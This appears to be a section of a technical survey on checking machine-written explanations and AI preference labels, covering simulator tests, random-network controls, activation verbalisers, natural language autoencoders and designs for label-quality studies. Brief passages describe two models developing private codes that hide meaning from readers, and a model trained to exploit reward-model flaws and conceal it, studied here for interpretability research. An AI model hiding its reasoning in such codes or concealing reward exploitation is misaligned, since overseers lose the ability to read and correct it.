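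On real data from common-sense questions, the adjustment reversed the ranking of one model's explanations and those written by people. Before adjustment, the simulator predicted 92.3% of the model's answers when given its explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given theirs. After adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, which was not distinguishable from zero.

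A leak isn't necessarily a fault. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% on a second task, which asked how two sentences were logically related. These high rates expose a weakness in the score, which gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight as groups, however small one group is. On the second task, the 3% of human explanations that didn't leak determined half of the result. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the score would be undefined if every explanation leaked.

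Asking people to rate the explanations didn't solve the problem. Crowdworkers' ratings showed little relation to the adjusted effect, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. When three of the researchers replaced the model as simulator on 600 items, the effects measured with them correlated at only 0.29 with those measured with the model. People can therefore rate an explanation highly even when it doesn't inform them, and how well an explanation informs a model is a limited guide to how well it informs a person.

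### Simulators that don't need the explanation

A further difficulty is that current language models can often do the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of small text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography. They chose test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

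Several simulators scored above 0.7 on some datasets when they were given only the task and the class names. To score that high, they had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its outputs. They may have made the same mistakes as the classifier, as judges from different companies often do, or some of the reference labels may have been wrong.

Explanations added little to this. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the class "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against the class. The simulator's average score on these biographies was 0.712 with either method. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier, even where the simulator disagreed with it, generally lowered the simulator's scores.

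Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" keeps the simulator from answering from general knowledge, but it also rewards any explanation that reveals which class is which. Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose entire explanation for a class was its original name, such as "surgeon". This baseline beat every real explanation method, although it contains no information about how the classifier makes its predictions.

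These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and ran without reasoning. Stronger ones might make better use of explanations, but they might also do better at the task without explanations. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the simulators did worse on their own.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Networks with random weights can serve as a sham control for explanation scores, much like the coin-flip labels in preference training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of those models. A Llama model then wrote and scored explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder.

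In the larger models, fuzzing scores for the randomised copies were similar to those for the trained networks. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in another control, which replaced each word's input with new random noise every time the word appeared.

That control suggests that random networks score well because a randomised copy still receives a consistent input for each word, so a feature can come to respond to one word. In one copy, the examples that activated a feature most strongly all contained the word "small", and the machine-written explanation described the feature as responding to adjectives of size. That explanation is too broad, but a scorer could still use it to pick out "small" in a sentence, even though the feature doesn't depend on anything a network learns from text.

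So a roughly correct explanation of something trivial can get a high score, even from an unbiased scorer. Heap and colleagues could partly separate the networks by measuring how many different words activated a feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features still had good explanations. The study therefore shows that an average explanation score is weak evidence that sparse autoencoders find anything of interest in trained networks, but it doesn't show that they find nothing.

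### Descriptions that repeat the input

A newer approach uses a *verbaliser* instead of example passages. A verbaliser is a language model that receives another network's activations as part of its input and describes them or answers questions about them. Its answers are useful if they contain *privileged information*, meaning information about the network that isn't available from the text the network was reading.

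Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with six sets of factual questions from earlier verbaliser studies, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text instead of the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two verbalisers and the text-only baseline both averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, the better verbaliser averaged 61% and the baseline 68%. A good result on these questions therefore can't show that a verbaliser has extracted anything beyond the input.

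The researchers then gave the network knowledge that the verbaliser lacked. They trained the network on biographies of imaginary people with invented countries, foods and sports, then asked the verbaliser about these people. The verbaliser got no answers right, perhaps partly because the answers were hard to read from the activations. In a larger version of the experiment, a simple classifier trained on the activations was right only 18–38% of the time.

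The reverse experiment avoids this uncertainty. The verbalisers had learned about the imaginary people and the network had not, so the network held no information about them. One of the verbalisers still gave the "correct" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. It must have been using what it had learned itself while appearing to report on the network. Someone who knew the biographies would have agreed with those answers, so agreement about the content is poor evidence that a description is true of the network.

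### Turning an activation into words and back

Natural language autoencoders are an attempt to train a verbaliser without labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the network under study. The verbaliser, V, turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text. The *reconstructor*, R, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error,

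error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

and the researchers report the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 1 minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

The verbaliser trains by reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of one activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each, and training makes the explanations with the smallest errors more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations at the same time, so it acts as a reward model that keeps adapting to the policy it scores, with no human judgment involved.

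The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the text is readable, so the two models could end up using any code that works for both. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser to summarise the text leading up to each activation, using examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, and trained the reconstructor to reconstruct activations from those summaries. After this training alone, the systems explained 30–40% of the variance. During reinforcement learning, a drift penalty like the one in RLHF kept the verbaliser close to this starting point. The finished systems explained 60–80% of the variance, and their explanations kept the style of Claude's summaries.

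The readable style therefore comes from the starting point and the penalty, and isn't itself evidence of accuracy. The researchers think enough further optimisation would probably produce an unreadable code.

### The evidence that the explanations are accurate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

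The explanations also became more useful in tests with known answers. On one set of classification questions, a grader that used explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations improved from 83% to 86% during training. But the researchers acknowledge that a model with the full input would probably do well on all of these tests, so the results don't establish that the explanations contain privileged information.

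Interventions give better evidence. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually completes the couplet with "rabbit", and explanations of its activation at the end of the first line mention a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation and made matching changes, such as "carrot" to "cheese". They then reconstructed an activation from each version of the explanation and added the difference between the two to the original activation. In about half of the attempts, this changed the rhyme, most often to "mouse" or "house".

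Adding the word "mouse" to the explanation might simply have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem by editing a word that doesn't name a number. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and altering the activation to match, made the model give odd numbers much more often.

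They also tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models and to hide this. AI agents that investigated the model with an autoencoder could identify the cause of this behaviour without access to the training data. The method was useful in practice, but this result doesn't show that the information came from the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model and may have drawn on its own memory of the training documents, as Li and colleagues' verbalisers apparently did.

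The explanations contained many false statements. One explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the passage never named. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were right more often than those that appeared once. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes and treating individual facts with suspicion.

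### False claims that reconstruction ignores

If false claims made reconstruction worse, training should have removed them. The researchers did find that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much individual claims matter by changing them one at a time:

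dependence on a claim = r(original explanation) − r(explanation with that claim changed)

Here r is reconstruction quality, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If replacing a king's correct name with a wrong one lowers r from 0.84 to 0.83 (an invented drop), training gives the correct name almost no advantage.

On a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, the average r was 0.84. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, and only 2.1% of the changes lowered r by more than 0.05. This share is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small.

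Much of the specific information was probably never in the activations. Simple classifiers recovered a passage's general meaning about three times as accurately as its specific facts. The verbaliser seems to have filled in details that the activation didn't contain, and those details didn't help the reconstructor.

Dingeto found a different failure in small artificial experiments where the exact contents of each activation were known. In all five standard runs, the two models developed *private codes*, in which the reconstruction depended on a false statement. For example, if the verbaliser always writes "mirror" when the activation represents a lamp, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild a lamp from "mirror", so the false word produces a high score. Paraphrasing might not reveal such a code, since "looking glass" could work just as well.

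A separately trained reconstructor reveals such coding. When Dingeto switched to one, the share of coded statements that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. Using a judge unrelated to the labeller makes sense for the same reason. These codes appeared in artificial data. In the released autoencoder, Dingeto found a different failure, missing details.

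In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. For four autoencoders released by Anthropic, a model judge found that the preceding text contradicted or didn't support 76–93% of the explanations' claims. But a different model that read only the explanations could still pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

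The 76–93% figure probably overstates how many claims about the network are false, because a correct claim about what it plans to write next would also count as unsupported. But some claims are clearly wrong, such as the three different names one explanation gave for a text in which a singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. Those names may still have helped the reconstructor by indicating that the text was about someone's real name.

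*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that reconstruction tests whether an explanation contains enough information to recover an activation, not whether it correctly describes the activation's role. Checking that description requires an intervention, such as the change from "reward" to "penalty".

Another option is to check claims independently of the text. Dingeto trained the network to keep chosen facts readable by a simple classifier, then compared the verbaliser's claims with that classifier's output. In a small Pythia model, the classifier scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. It remained accurate (95%) when an adversary rewrote explanations to make false claims while still getting good reconstruction scores. The drawback is that developers must decide in advance which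 facts to make checkable, whereas a free-form description is appealing because it might include something nobody thought to ask about.

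## Designing a training study that bears on agreement

Most of the training studies described so far lack a comparison they would need to provide evidence about agreement. Lee and colleagues used human evaluators but no sham labels, while Devanathan and colleagues used sham labels but did not have humans evaluate the students trained on them. A single study of AI preference labels could include both sham labels and human evaluation.

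### The same answers with eight sets of labels

The researchers start with a set of prompts and have the SFT baseline write two answers to each. Because one model writes both answers, a labeller can't do well just by recognising the better writer. Every student trains on the same pairs, and only the labels differ:

| Labels | How researchers make them | What the student's score measures |
|---|---|---|
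| Human | A person chooses an answer in each pair | What this procedure achieves with human judgment |
| AI | The labeller chooses | The result in question |
| AI, corrupted (four sets) | They reverse 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the AI labels at random | How much the score depends on label quality |
| Sham | They toss a coin for each pair | The gain that appears without any preference |
| Length | They always favour the longer answer | The gain from length alone |

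A control meant to randomise only the labels can easily change the pairs too. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a small model to prefer some correct maths solutions to others, using a score based on how the model's uncertainty varied over each solution. For the control, they picked two correct solutions to each problem at random and labelled one as preferred. Students trained on the real preferences scored 1.25 points higher on average. But the real preferences always paired the highest-scoring solution with the lowest-scoring one, so the two groups of students saw different solutions as well as different labels. A stricter control would keep the original pairs and choose the preferred solution in each at random.

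When labels are scores or weights, researchers can make sham labels by shuffling the real ones. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) describes a control that runs the same training procedure on permuted labels. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shuffled preference weights among the responses to each prompt, ten times in each of four settings. The real weights did more than any of the shuffled ones to strengthen the model's preference for the responses people liked. With only ten shuffles in a single setting, though, real weights that were no better than shuffled ones would still come first one time in eleven (p = 0.09). Getting to p = 0.05 takes 19 shuffles.

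The corrupted labels show how sensitive the study is. If the AI labels agree with people on 75% of pairs, reversing a share e of them at random gives

agreement rate = 0.75(1 − e) + 0.25e = 0.75 − 0.5e

The four corrupted sets therefore agree with people on 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% of pairs, and the coin flips on 50%. If the students' scores hardly change between 75% and 60%, the study can't distinguish a labeller at 75% from one at 60%. To reduce noise, researchers should reverse the same pairs for every student, as in *PLC-DPO* (2026), and keep those pairs reversed as they add more at each step. This series covers only random errors. Cho and colleagues found that a training method that works despite random errors can still fail when the errors depend on length, so a second series with length-dependent errors would be useful.

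Researchers should also choose the main outcome in advance. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reversed up to half of a set of labels recording which of two preferences was stronger. With half reversed, win rates fell for both versions of the method, but one version's accuracy on test pairs rose slightly. That accuracy alone would have suggested that the labels didn't matter.

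Training on the length labels may produce a surprisingly good student. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that a reward based purely on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised models.

### Training runs and evaluators

The training method has to be the same for every set of labels, because a change of method can more than make up for bad labels. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), some students were trained with a modified form of DPO on data with 10–30% of labels reversed. Judged by a reward model, they won 53–55% of comparisons against students trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels. Researchers can fix the drift penalty β for all the students or tune it with equal effort for each set of labels, but tuning it only for the AI labels would favour those labels.

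One run per set of labels is too few, because results vary with the random seed. When Cho and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three further seeds, the win rate of one standard method was 31.4 ± 1.4. If the 1.4 is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2 points. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power would then take about eight runs per set of labels, before counting evaluation error. Researchers should also repeat the study with students from two or three model families, since a student's earlier training affects how much it gains.

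Two or more judges unrelated to the labeller can score every student. Human evaluators should compare the AI-labelled student directly with the students trained on human, sham and length labels, with ties allowed. They shouldn't be the people who labelled the training pairs, because the human-labelled student would then have learned its own evaluators' tastes. To show that two students are equal, the researchers also need to choose an equivalence margin beforehand.

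### Recovery measured from sham labels

Suppose the human evaluators give these win rates over the SFT baseline, which scores 50 against itself: 66 for the sham-labelled student, 68 for the AI-labelled one and 70 for the human-labelled one. *Recovery* is the share of the human-labelled student's gain that the AI-labelled student also achieves:

recovery = (AI student − starting point) / (human student − starting point)

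Recovery is 18/20, or 90%, when measured from the baseline, but 2/4, or 50%, when measured from the sham-labelled student. The first figure is higher because it includes 16 points that training on coin-flip labels also produced.

Recovery from sham is the better measure, but it is much less precise because its denominator is small. If each trained student's score has a standard error of half a point, the 95% interval is roughly 83–97% for recovery from the baseline and 20–80% for recovery from sham. Recovery from sham is meaningless when human labels barely beat coin flips, as in Devanathan and colleagues' experiment, where the student trained on human labels scored 6.72 and the one trained on coin flips scored 6.70.

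Nor is recovery an agreement rate. Coin flips match a person's choice on half of all pairs, yet their recovery is zero by definition.

### Outcomes that would count against agreement

The researchers should write down before training which results would count against the labels. These invented win rates show some of the possible patterns:

| Sham | Length | AI, 30% reversed | AI | Human | Interpretation |
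|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 60 | 63 | 69 | 70 | For agreement: the score depends on the labels, and AI labels do nearly as well as human ones |
| 56 | 60 | 56 | 56 | 70 | Against: human labels helped, but AI labels did no better than coin flips |
| 56 | 60 | 66 | 62 | 70 | Against: the student improved when researchers spoiled its AI labels |
| 56 | 69 | 63 | 69 | 70 | Unclear: a preference for length could explain the AI labels' whole advantage |
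| 69 | 69 | 70 | 70 | 70 | No evidence: almost any labels would have done |

The last pattern is the easiest to misread, because a study with only the AI and human labels would report a perfect tie.

Differences between evaluators or between students can also reveal problems with the labels. If the judges rate the student trained on AI labels as equal to the one trained on human labels, but people clearly prefer the second, the AI labels probably reflect preferences that models share with each other but not with people. If AI labels work well for a small student and badly for a larger one, they may contain errors that only the larger one could learn.

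### What 800 human labels can settle

To train the human-labelled student, researchers need a person's choice on every training pair. Once they have those choices, they can calculate the agreement rate without training anything, and a sample is enough. For an agreement rate p and a 95% margin of error m, the number of pairs needed is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating an agreement rate near 75% to within 3 percentage points takes 800 randomly chosen pairs. At the $0.67 per label that Lee and colleagues estimated, this direct audit costs about $540. Collecting labels from three people for each pair costs about $1,600 and also shows how often people agree with each other.

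The training study requires far more resources. It trains each of three student models eight times on each of the human, AI, sham and length labels, and three times on each corrupted set, for a total of 132 runs. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used about 11 hours on one GPU for each DPO run with a 4-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 132 runs take roughly 1,400 GPU-hours. The study also needs tens of thousands of human labels.

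The audit can also find systematic errors if researchers know what to look for. In the earlier example, one labeller made random errors and the other made errors that always favoured the longer answer. In an audit of 800 pairs, people would prefer the shorter answer in about 400. The first labeller would agree with people on about 70% of those and the second on about 40%, a difference far too large to be chance. Studying rarer kinds of pairs requires a larger sample. If 15% of pairs are difficult in some way, a random sample of 800 contains only about 120 of them, and an agreement rate near 50% on those has a margin of error of 9 points.

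Training a student on the labels shows whether it inherits their errors, which an agreement rate can't show. The trained student also produces new answers, which the AI labeller may judge less reliably than the original pairs. Researchers can test for this by repeating the audit on pairs of the student's answers, with the labeller and people judging the same pairs.

A student's score can't replace the human labels in either audit, because it can't reveal every error in the AI labels. Finding the errors it misses requires *anchor labels*, a small set of trusted labels used to check or correct the others. In Li and Cai's simulations, deciding whether each of several students would be more accurate than its training labels required 100–110 anchors when all the decisions depended on the same unknown quantity. When each decision depended on a different quantity, the number rose from 175 anchors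 for two decisions to 749 for 256 decisions. These figures come from synthetic data, but none exceeds the size of the audit.

### Correcting AI labels with anchor labels

Instead of only measuring the disagreement between AI and human labels, researchers can use it in training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this with a corrected form of DPO:

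1. People label a small set of pairs, the anchors. The AI labeller labels those pairs too, along with a much larger set.
2. The researchers calculate the DPO loss on the large set with AI labels.
3. On the anchors, they calculate the loss once with the AI labels and once with the human labels. The difference estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss.
4. If a different model wrote the anchors' answers, they give more weight to the anchors that resemble the large set. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart supplies the weights.
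5. They subtract the estimated distortion and train the student on the result:

corrected loss = loss(AI labels, large set) − [loss(AI labels, anchors) − loss(human labels, anchors)]

On an anchor where the person and the AI agree, the two terms in the brackets cancel. Suppose the person chooses Summary 2 in the girlfriend pair and the AI chooses Summary 1. The brackets then reduce to r₂ − r₁, the difference between the policy's implied rewards, because log σ(d) − log σ(−d) = d. Subtracting this from the loss pushes the policy towards Summary 2. If the AI chose the longer summary in most of the disagreements, they together push the policy away from length, which affects other summaries too.

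Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for flipped labels required random errors and a known flip rate. This correction estimates the pattern of errors from the anchors, so it can handle a bias towards length. One risk is that, unlike in ordinary DPO, the push from a disagreement doesn't weaken as the policy comes to favour the person's choice. A flexible policy could in principle lower the loss indefinitely by memorising the anchors where the labeller and the person disagree. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming bounded rewards and limiting the policy's complexity. Under those conditions, the number of anchors needed for a given precision is proportional to the disagreement rate, so a labeller that disagrees with people on 30% of pairs needs three times as many as one that disagrees on 10%.

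They tested the method on three tasks with AI labellers that they had deliberately biased. The sentiment labeller favoured the first answer, the summary labeller favoured longer summaries, and the dialogue labeller favoured text that was likely under its own model. These labellers agreed with the target labels on only 63–67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the training labels were target labels. The table compares ordinary DPO on the mixture, the corrected method, and DPO with target labels throughout:

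| Task and judge | Mixed labels | Corrected | All target labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, reward model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% | 55% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% | 29% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% | 41% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% | 35% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% | 31% |

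The correction helped in every row, but the target labels didn't come directly from people. Haiku labelled the summaries and dialogue, and a reward model labelled the sentiment data. The experiment therefore shows that a few labels from one model can correct a bias in another model's labels, but not how well the method works with inconsistent human labels. Luna played no part in the labelling, so its judgments are the better test. Using those judgments, the dialogue gain was 1.6 points, which is only about 1.2 standard errors if the two win rates are independent. The reported errors also leave out variation between training runs.

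Even a few anchors helped somewhat. With target labels on 5% of 14,764 summary prompts, or about 740 pairs, the correction raised the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5% with Haiku as the judge, but only from 69.5% to 69.9% with Luna. With labels on 10%, the gains were 5.5 points with Haiku and 2.2 with Luna. The human labels from an 800-pair audit could therefore also serve as anchors, although a larger set would probably help more.

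Xia and colleagues' second method, DIPO, applies the same kind of correction to a judge's estimate of a win rate, and this correction is also useful for evaluating students. Suppose a judge gives a student a win rate of 68% on 5,000 prompts. On 400 prompts that people also judged, the judge gives the student 67% and people give it 61%. The corrected estimate is 68 − (67 − 61), or 62%. Whether this is more precise than the 400 human verdicts alone depends on how often the judge and people disagree. The human verdicts alone have a standard error of 2.4 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points if the judge and people disagree on 10% of prompts, but 2.8 if they disagree on 30%. In the second case, the researchers would do better to give the judge less weight or ignore it.

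As a training method, DIPO gave mixed results. On summaries, it beat its uncorrected counterpart with Haiku as judge (69.8% against 65.6%) but not with Luna (67.0% against 67.7%). A variant with an extra term for the target labels reached 75.8% with Haiku and 72.2% with Luna. Xia and colleagues note that this term also halves the effective drift penalty, so part of the improvement may have come from letting the student move further from its starting point.

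### Gains as a share of the gap between AI and true labels

Ding and colleagues studied which comparisons to send to people when there is money for only some of them. Their "people" were synthetic personas, whose preferences a model had generated, and the researchers treated those preferences as the truth. The AI labels were the student model's own predictions, before training, of what each persona would prefer. They replaced 20% of these with true labels, trained the student with DPO, and measured how accurately it predicted preferences on new comparisons. They report the result as

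share of the gap = (mixed labels − all AI labels) / (all true labels − all AI labels)

This starts from a student that had the same training on the same answers, so gains from the procedure don't inflate the share. But it measures how much the true labels add, not how good the AI labels were. In the earlier example, if a student trained with 20% human labels scored 69, it would close half of the gap between 68 and 70, whatever the sham-labelled student scored.

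Ding and colleagues' method of choosing comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap with Qwen3-4B as the student. It uses three larger models to pick comparisons whose AI label is likely to be wrong, and gives extra weight to a chosen group and to personas whose preferences the AI labels represent badly. Choosing 20% at random closed only about 36–43% of the gap, by their published scores, so much of the benefit came from the selection.

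The same method looks very different with another student. These scores are for the African personas, on new comparisons, where 100 would mean perfect predictions:

| Student | All AI labels | 20% true labels | All true labels | Gain | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.4 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 1.4 | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0 | 81.8 | 86.1 | 1.8 | 30% |

Llama gained more from the true labels but closed a much smaller share of the gap, because its gap was nearly four times as large. A study should therefore always report the share alongside the scores used to calculate it. The share can also exceed 100%, because the fully labelled student is a reference point, not an upper limit. It reached 105% for the 10% of new North American personas whose preferences Qwen predicted worst.

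A small human evaluation gave a less clear result. Thirteen raters ranked written answers from students in a related set of training runs by how well the answers suited a persona. The student with 20% true labels had almost the same average rank as the fully labelled one (2.30 and 2.31, where 1 is best), but it came first 27% of the time, compared with 38% for the fully labelled one. The 20% sample therefore closed the whole gap if researchers measure average rank, but not if they count first places.

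### The same controls for explanations

A study of machine-written explanations can use the same structure, with features in place of preference pairs and a scorer in place of the student. The researchers fix the features, the test passages and the scorer, then compare each feature's own explanation with two sham controls. In one, they shuffle the explanations so that each feature receives another's, preferably from a feature in the same layer that is active about as often. In the other, they explain and score features from a copy of the network with random weights.

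Shuffling the explanations removes the match between each explanation and its feature, while using a random network removes the effect of training. In a hypothetical example, detection scores might be 0.52 for shuffled explanations, 0.70 for explanations of the random network, and 0.74 for explanations of the trained network. The 0.22 lead over shuffled explanations would show that the explanations contain information about their own features. Only 0.04 of the score would depend on the network having learned anything, because even a feature in a random network can respond consistently to a single word.

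Human-written explanations of the same features would set the upper reference point for recovery, and a control would again set the lower one. For the direct audit, people would read each explanation and predict which passages activate the feature. The passages should include near misses, such as "2001" for a neuron that responds only to "2000". The researchers should average over several random draws of examples before comparing individual features.
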